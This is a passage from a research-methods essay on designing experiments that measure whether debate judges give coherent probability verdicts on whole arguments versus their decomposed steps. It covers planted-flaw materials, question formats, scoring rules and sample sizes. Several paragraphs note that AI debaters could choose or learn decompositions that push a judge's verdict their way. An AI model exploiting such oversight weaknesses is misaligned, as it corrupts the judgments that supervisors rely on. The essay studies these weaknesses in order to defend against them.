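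Errors in the same direction distort the recomposed verdict much more. If every answer is 0.02 too low, the verdict is 0.06 too low for the five-step argument and 0.20 too low for the twenty-step one. This is why the noise model's pull towards 0.5 distorts the verdict so badly.

Some decompositions reduce error instead. The crane claim's probability of 0.84 was calculated from 0.59 for the argument and 0.6 for the bridge holding even if a step is wrong. If each of those is typically off by 0.05 and the errors are unrelated, the 0.84 is typically off by only about 0.03. Only part of an error in either number carries through to the final answer, whereas in a conjunction nearly all of an error in one step does.

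The effect of assuming independence also depends on how the parts fit together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that treating related research results as independent makes a safety assessment overconfident, because several results can share one mistake. When steps are joined by "and", the same assumption usually makes the verdict too low. This would happen with the two steps of the bridge argument that rely on one inspection.

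Recomposition works best when the parts are clear and the rule for combining them is known. Jhang found that models made almost no errors when they wrote out a short calculation from the probabilities in a problem. The direct verdict should do better when the evidence is spread across the whole. In one of the reviews that Ought used, a paragraph was favourable to the film overall, but no single sentence gave much evidence of its quality. Under one pass mark, the step-by-step method rejected 12 true claims, and for six of them the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small argument.

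A supervisor can use both verdicts instead of choosing one. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof by Leitgeb and Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth. For example, the judge who gives "no flaw" 0.80 and each of the five first-flaw claims 0.08 has a total of 1.20 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.033 from each of the six answers leaves about 0.77 for "no flaw" and 0.047 for each first-flaw claim. This lowers the sum of the squared errors by about 0.007, whether the argument is sound or has its first flaw in any of the five steps.

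That gain is guaranteed but tiny, and it applies to the six answers as a group. If the argument is sound, the original 0.80 was better than the adjusted 0.77. The adjustment also treats all six answers as equally reliable, which they may not be. In a similar experiment, Jhang asked models for the probabilities of three exhaustive options together and scaled them to add up to 1. This reduced the error somewhat, but with no confirmed gain in accuracy.

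A large gap may be more useful as a warning. In *Latent Coherence*, persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and signaled that the model's answers were wrong. If the same holds for debate judges, a supervisor could send the arguments with the largest gaps for closer checking without knowing which of the two verdicts was wrong. A small gap would be less reassuring, because a judge could be almost perfectly coherent without reading any of the arguments, by giving every five-step argument a probability of 0.50 and each step 0.87 given the earlier ones.

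## How could an experiment measure the gap?

In one workable design, judges read a short argument, sometimes with a debate about it, and then each answer one of several questions about whether the argument is sound. Some questions produce a direct verdict, and the answers to others are combined into a recomposed one. If all the judges have read the same material, any average difference between the two verdicts comes from how the researcher asked.

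### Arguments with a planted flaw

Each argument has five numbered steps, and the compound claim is "all five steps are correct", so the claim is equivalent to the steps by construction. Every argument has a sound version and a version with one false step, and each judge sees only one version. The researcher could calculate the gap without knowing which arguments are sound, but needs to know this to pay judges for accurate estimates and to see which verdict was closer to the truth.

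Recchia and colleagues made materials like this for *FindTheFlaws*. For one set, called Modified TheoremQA, they took expert solutions to mathematical and technical problems, turned each sentence into a numbered step, and had GPT-4 insert an error and record where it was. After they checked everything by hand, 95 of the 187 problems with detailed solutions remained. In four of those, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer, so a judge who approved the answer would have been correct. The experiment therefore has to ask judges about the steps rather than the final answer.

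Another set, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct and a deceptive solution. Experts edited most of the deceptive solutions to make the errors subtle, and the researchers told them to leave no doubt about which step contained the first error. The solutions would suit AI judges, although a model may have seen them in training, but most people couldn't follow them and might answer 0.5 to everything. For human judges, it would be better to write everyday arguments like the one about the bridge and check them in the same way.

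The flaw should be a false statement that could have been true, such as a wrong figure for rust. If step 2 says that 17 × 3 is 54, it makes little sense to ask how likely step 3 is "if step 2 is correct". Flaws of reasoning also need care. For *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, GPT-5.2 inserted fallacies into 174 arguments that an automated system had reconstructed. A fallacy can lie in the move from one statement to the next, so that move would need its own numbered step. Otherwise every step could be correct and the argument still bad.

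### The questions

There are five questions, because the direct question comes in two forms:

| Question | Example | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, claim | How probable is it that all five steps are correct? | Direct verdict |
| Direct, denial | How probable is it that at least one step is wrong? | One minus the direct verdict, if the judge treats the two forms alike |
| Listed | How probable is it that there is a flaw in the drawings, the rust estimate, the strength of the girders, the weight of the crane or the strength of the other parts? | The effect of naming the parts |
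| Conditional (five questions) | If steps 1 and 2 are correct, how probable is it that step 3 is also correct? | Recomposed verdict: the product of the answers |
| First-flaw (five questions) | How probable is it that steps 1 and 2 are correct but step 3 is wrong? | Recomposed verdict: one minus the sum of the answers |

The conditional wording follows Zhu and colleagues, who asked students how likely one kind of weather was if the day also had another. A judge who is certain that step 2 is wrong can answer zero and skip the remaining conditional questions, because the product is then zero regardless of the other answers.

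Half of the judges read a debate after each argument and half read only the argument, which makes ten conditions. In each debate, one AI debater says the argument is sound and the other says it has a flaw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a format that would work. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time in each round so that neither could have the last word. Every debate also had a copy with the two sides' arguments swapped, so that neither side always came first.

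Everyone in the debate half reads the whole transcript before seeing a question. This keeps the evidence the same for every question, but it makes the experiment less like recursive debate, where the judge would see only the branch that led to one leaf. A judge who has read about every step may also overlook fewer flaws, so the experiment could underestimate the gap in a protocol that shows the judge less.

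If the gap is smaller after a debate, the cause might be the opponent's objections or just the extra reading. To help separate these, another group could read a text of the same length by a single AI adviser that defends one side (consultancy). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, consultancy made no clear difference to accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%, but its effect on coherence could be different.

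### Letting a debater choose the parts

In a real debate, the debaters choose how to split the claim. To test how much that choice affects the verdict, an experiment could include some ten-step arguments and let the defender and the opponent each group the steps into two to ten parts. Different judges would then answer conditional questions about each grouping. The effect is the difference between the two recomposed verdicts, which would be zero for a coherent judge.

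Noise alone could make it large. Take a noisy judge with d = 0.05 and an underlying probability of 0.80 for the whole argument, spread evenly over the steps. The direct verdict averages 0.77, and the recomposed verdict depends on the grouping:

| Grouping of the ten steps | Recomposed verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of five steps | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Five parts of two steps | 0.63 | 0.14 |
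| Ten single steps | 0.48 | 0.29 |

A defender who chose two parts would gain 0.25 over an opponent who chose ten. The researcher should also test all three groupings without a debater, because this shows how the gap grows with the number of parts while the argument stays the same. Short and long arguments differ in other ways too, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the number of parts.

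Debaters might also reword the parts, so someone who doesn't know which side wrote a decomposition should check that it is still equivalent to the original ten steps. A more serious problem is that an AI debater without practice may fail to identify which decomposition helps it. Finding no advantage would then be only weak evidence about debaters that have trained for a long time. The researcher can partly correct for this by telling each debater how the protocol combines the answers and letting it try several decompositions on an AI judge before choosing one.

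### The same judges or different ones?

If the same person judges both the whole argument and its parts, the researcher can measure that person's own gap and needs fewer people. But someone who has just answered 0.9 for each of five parts may guess the purpose of the next question and multiply those answers. Jhang notes the same problem with asking a model about a joint claim and its parts in a single prompt, which makes the constraint between the answers obvious. The experiment would then measure how well judges repair an inconsistency after noticing it, and a debate judge who rules on only one leaf has no chance to do that.

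If different judges answer each question, no judge has inconsistent answers to reconcile. But people differ a lot in how high they set probabilities, which adds noise to the comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, each person judged only one debate, to keep one debate from influencing the judgment of another. This design needs a new participant for every new judgment.

One compromise is for each judge to read five different arguments and answer a different one of the five questions about each. The pairing of arguments and questions rotates from judge to judge, so every argument gets every question. No judge gives two verdicts on the same argument, but the analysis can still correct for a judge who gives high answers to everything. A judge may learn from the first-flaw questions to look for flaws in later arguments, so the order has to vary as well. Repeating the analysis with only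 each judge's first argument would show whether this learning affects the results.

A smaller group can then give both verdicts on the same argument a week apart, half starting with the direct question and half with the conditional ones. If their average gap is much smaller than the gap between different judges, they are probably remembering their first answers and adjusting the later ones to match. This is easier to avoid with AI judges, because each question can go to the same model in a fresh conversation.

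The same judge should answer all five conditional questions about an argument, and the researcher should multiply each judge's answers together before averaging over judges. Suppose half the judges give every step 0.8 and the other half give every step 1. If they are coherent, their direct verdicts are 0.33 and 1, which average 0.66. Averaging the answers to each step first gives 0.9 per step, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.59. The researcher would then find a gap of 0.07 even though no individual judge has one.

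### Probabilities, and how to pay for them

The judges have to give probabilities, because yes-or-no answers can look inconsistent even when the beliefs behind them are coherent. But people tend to round. In the first experiment by Costello and Watts, participants rounded about 55% of their answers to a multiple of five points. Rounding hardly matters for a verdict on a whole argument, but if a judge thinks each of five steps has a probability of 0.97 and answers 0.95 for each, the product falls from 0.86 to 0.77. Rounding up to 1 would hide the judge's doubt entirely. Letting judges type decimals, or answer in the form "wrong 1 time in ___", would help.

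Liu and colleagues paid a bonus for picking the right suspect. That is a good incentive for a choice, but it gives someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 95% sure the same reason to give the same answer. A quadratic scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. If the judge answers p, the score is

1 − (p − x)²,

where x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A judge who believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.84 from answering 0.8, 0.80 from answering 1, and 0.75 from answering 0.5.

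If the score is paid in money, a cautious judge may shade every answer towards 0.5, because that answer earns 0.75 whatever the truth is. This would be hard to distinguish from noise, which also pulls answers towards 0.5. Using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize removes the incentive to shade, because a judge who wants the prize should make that chance as high as possible.

The researcher should score one randomly drawn question per judge, so that nobody can hedge one answer against another. An answer about step 3 given steps 1 and 2 counts only if those two steps are correct. Payment can discourage careless or strategic answers, but it won't make people precise, because answering 0.75 instead of 0.80 lowers the chance of the prize by only a quarter of a percentage point.

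The conditional questions should follow the order of the argument, with one question per screen. The first-flaw questions should appear in random order because people in Brenner and Koehler's study of Oscar nominees gave more to whichever film they judged first.

### Longer questions, hints and scatter

The listed question is longer than the direct one, and length alone might change the answer. The control is the direct question padded with filler to the same length, such as a sentence saying that the steps appear above in their original order and that the judge may take as long as needed. Before the experiment, a separate group should rate whether the filler makes a flaw sound more or less likely.

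Listing the parts may also hint that they matter. Judges who see "the rust estimate" in the question could reasonably suspect that the researcher knows something about the rust. An experiment can test this by varying who made the list. Some judges learn that a computer program lists the steps of every argument automatically, some that the defender wrote the list, and some that the opponent did. The researcher doesn't need to deceive the judges, because a complete list of the five steps is the same whoever writes it. If the list raises the judged probability of a flaw only when the opponent wrote it, the judges are treating it as evidence.

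The contents of the list matter too. One version names all five steps, and another names two far-fetched failures followed by "or any other flaw". Far-fetched examples can lower a judgment, so a researcher who used only one kind of list might be wrong about whether unpacking generally raises or lowers judgments.

Some judges will skim. Liu and colleagues set a minimum viewing time for each turn of the debate, and they dropped 31 of 400 people for reading faster than 400 words a minute or failing a question about the story. The exclusion rule has to be public before the data come in, because careless judges' answers are probably noisier and dropping them may shrink the gap.

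Asking a judge the same question several times shows how much their answers vary. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* notes that this requires several comparable judgments from the same person, which are often hard to get. Zhu and colleagues asked students each of 40 questions about the weather three times, in shuffled blocks, within half an hour. People will remember their answers about a bridge more easily than their answers about frost, so repeats should come after several other arguments or in another session.

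Scatter isn't the same thing as the pull towards 0.5. In Costello and Watts's model, the variance of a judge's answers is

d(1 − d)/m,

where m is the number of remembered cases. Answers that typically vary by 0.03 could come from d = 0.05 with about 53 cases or from d = 0.20 with about 178. Both judges look equally steady, but the second has a pull four times as strong. Repeats therefore can't provide d by themselves.

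An experiment can measure the gap by combining answers to different questions. An extra group of judges answers five questions about steps 2 and 4 of an argument, in random order: whether step 2 is correct, whether step 4 is correct, whether both are, whether at least one is, and whether step 2 is correct but step 4 is wrong. Answers to the first four questions listed give the combination in which noise should cancel. Answers to the first, third and fifth give one of the combinations that should average d.

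### Estimating the gap

Each judge now has one verdict on the whole argument for each question, either given directly or calculated. A suitable statistical model for comparing the direct and conditional questions is

verdict = baseline + gap × D + judge + argument + (argument's own deviation) × D + error,

where D is 1 for a direct verdict and 0 for a recomposed one. The judge term absorbs the habit of giving high or low answers, and the argument term absorbs the fact that some arguments are more convincing. The coefficient "gap" is the average decomposition gap, with its sign. Adding a term for debate, and one for debate combined with D, shows whether debate changes the gap. The researcher should also estimate the gap for sound and flawed versions separately.

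The average gap can be zero even if the verdicts disagree by a lot, because the gap might be +0.2 on half the arguments and −0.2 on the rest. The spread of the individual arguments' deviations from the average shows this disagreement. That spread has to be estimated from the model because the raw gaps also vary by chance. If the raw gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each is typically off by 0.08 because few judges saw the argument, the real spread is √(0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.06.

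Ordinary regression assumes that answers vary equally across the scale. *Noise in Cognition* describes a task in which people repeatedly estimated how common certain shapes were on a screen. Their answers varied most near 0.5 and followed a binomial distribution, the pattern produced by counting successes in a random sample. Answers about single steps will mostly lie near 1 and vary less than verdicts on whole arguments. A model with binomial-type variation would account for this difference. A simpler safeguard is to recalculate the gap on many random resamples of whole arguments and whole judges and see how much it varies.

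The estimate of d then predicts how large a gap noise alone would produce, which can be compared with the measured gap. Suppose the direct verdict averages 0.80, the conditional answers multiply to 0.60, and the combinations give d = 0.03. The underlying probability of the whole argument is then (0.80 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.82. With five equally probable steps, noise would lower the recomposed verdict to 0.71. Noise would therefore account for 0.09 of the 0.20 gap, and the remaining 0.11 would need another explanation.

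This calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of d. In Costello and Watts's first experiment, individual values of the cancelling combination had a standard deviation of 27.1 points. With that much spread, it takes about 314 independent sets of answers to estimate the average to within 3 points (0.03) either way.

### How many judges?

Suppose the true gap is 0.10 and verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.25. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With different judges for each question, the number of judgments needed per question is

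n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.10² ≈ 98.

If the same judges give both verdicts and their answers correlate at 0.5, 49 judges are enough, but they may notice a mismatch between their answers and repair it. The standard deviation of 0.25 is a guess, so a pilot study should measure it first, especially since multiplying five answers may make the recomposed verdicts vary more.

Both numbers treat every judgment as independent, but ten judges who read the same argument tend to agree with one another. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between arguments. If it is 0.2 and each argument gets k judgments, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × 0.2:

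| Judgments per argument | Factor | Judgments per question | Arguments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 98 | 98 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 176 | 36 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 274 | 28 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 470 | 24 |

Adding judges to the same few arguments soon stops helping. Even with unlimited judges, this formula requires about 20 arguments. It somewhat overestimates the number needed here, because every question is asked about every argument, so an unusually convincing argument raises both verdicts. The only variation between arguments that still matters is in the size of the gap, and nobody knows how large that variation is.

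With ten judgments per argument, the design needs 274 judgments in each of its ten conditions. Each judge supplies five, so the design needs 548 judges. If careless readers are as common as in Liu and colleagues' study, the researcher should recruit nearly 600. Paying them for 40 minutes each at that study's rate of $18 an hour would cost about $7,000 before prizes. The extra groups for the controls, the noise questions and the debaters' decompositions would add to this.

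Detecting whether debate *changes* the gap is harder because it requires comparing two gaps, each with its own error. Detecting a change of 0.10 takes twice as many judgments per condition as detecting a gap of 0.10. With 274 judgments per condition, the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect is about 0.14.

Stating the target in probability points is safer than relying on a standard label such as "medium". *Humans Correct Their Judgments* planned for a "medium" interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs, and calculated a minimum of 200 participants in ten groups. If verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.25, a medium effect of debate on the gap under the same convention would be a change of 0.25, which is larger than most gaps anyone would expect to find.

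### Showing that judges are consistent

If the average gap isn't significantly different from zero, judges may be consistent, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, for example, some participants answered a question about the point they had seen debated, and others answered one about a related point. Accuracy after the debate differed by only 0.8 percentage points between the groups. The paper says this suggests that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points, and the benefit on the debated question was about 16 points, so the data are also consistent with most of the benefit not carrying over.

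An equivalence test assumes that the average gap is large unless the data show that it is small. Before collecting data, the researcher sets a tolerated range for the gap, such as −0.05 to +0.05. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of +0.05 or more and the other to rule out a gap of −0.05 or less. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the average gap is within the tolerated range. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05. An interval from −0.02 to +0.06 would fail, even though it includes zero.

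The tolerated gap should depend on how a protocol uses the answers. If five steps each have a probability of about 0.95, an error of 0.01 in every step moves the product by about 0.04. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires each step to be accurate to about 0.01, which may be stricter than necessary if the protocol only compares the result with 0.5.

A narrower tolerance requires more judgments. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 0.05 requires about 428 judgments per question when different judges answer each question, or 214 judges who answer both. With ten judgments per argument, the requirement rises from 428 to about 1,200. The main design, with 274, could show only that the gap is smaller than about 0.10.

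Passing the test on the average isn't enough if debaters can choose what to argue about. If the average gap is zero but the gaps for individual arguments have a standard deviation of 0.15, about a third of the arguments have a gap of more than 0.15 in one direction or the other, and a debater could learn to find them. The researcher should therefore also set a limit on the spread in advance.

### Three invented results

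The numbers below are made up. They show average answers for a sound five-step argument if each explanation were right:

| Measure | Support theory | Noise | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| There is a flaw | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| There is a flaw, with all five steps listed | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| There is a flaw, with two far-fetched failures listed | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
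| Product of the conditional answers | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sum of the first-flaw answers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.67 |

In the support-theory column, naming the steps within one question makes a flaw seem more likely, and asking about each first flaw separately makes it seem more likely still. As in the earlier example, the gap is smaller with conditional questions. The rise from 0.20 to 0.25 is the most informative result but one of the hardest to establish, because it takes about 392 judgments per question even if they are all independent. If the rise disappears when judges learn that a computer program made the list, the judges were probably taking the list as a hint.

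In the noise column, the first-flaw total is the same, but the lists have no effect. Showing that they have no effect requires an equivalence test, because a small experiment would also fail to detect an effect of 0.05. The noise explanation also predicts the size of the gap. The combinations of questions about two steps should give a d of about 0.05, and the gap should grow with the number of parts roughly as in the ten-step example. If d were 0.01, noise would be far too weak to explain a gap of 0.15.

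In the averaging column, the judge gives 0.9 to each step and to the whole argument, so the conditional questions produce a gap of 0.31. Naming two failures at 0.02 each alongside "any other flaw" at 0.10 lowers the judged probability of a flaw to 0.05. If the judge also averages within the first-flaw questions, its answers to them add up to an impossible 2.67. "Steps 1 to 4 are correct but step 5 is wrong" contains four likely parts and one unlikely one, so it gets 0.74, compared with 0.10 for "step 1 is wrong". First-flaw answers that rise steeply from step 1 to step 5 would be strong evidence of averaging.

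The lowering effect of far-fetched failures doesn't by itself show that judges average, because *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* also predicts it. Arguments with one weak step can help show whether they do, since a judge who averages rates the whole argument above that step.
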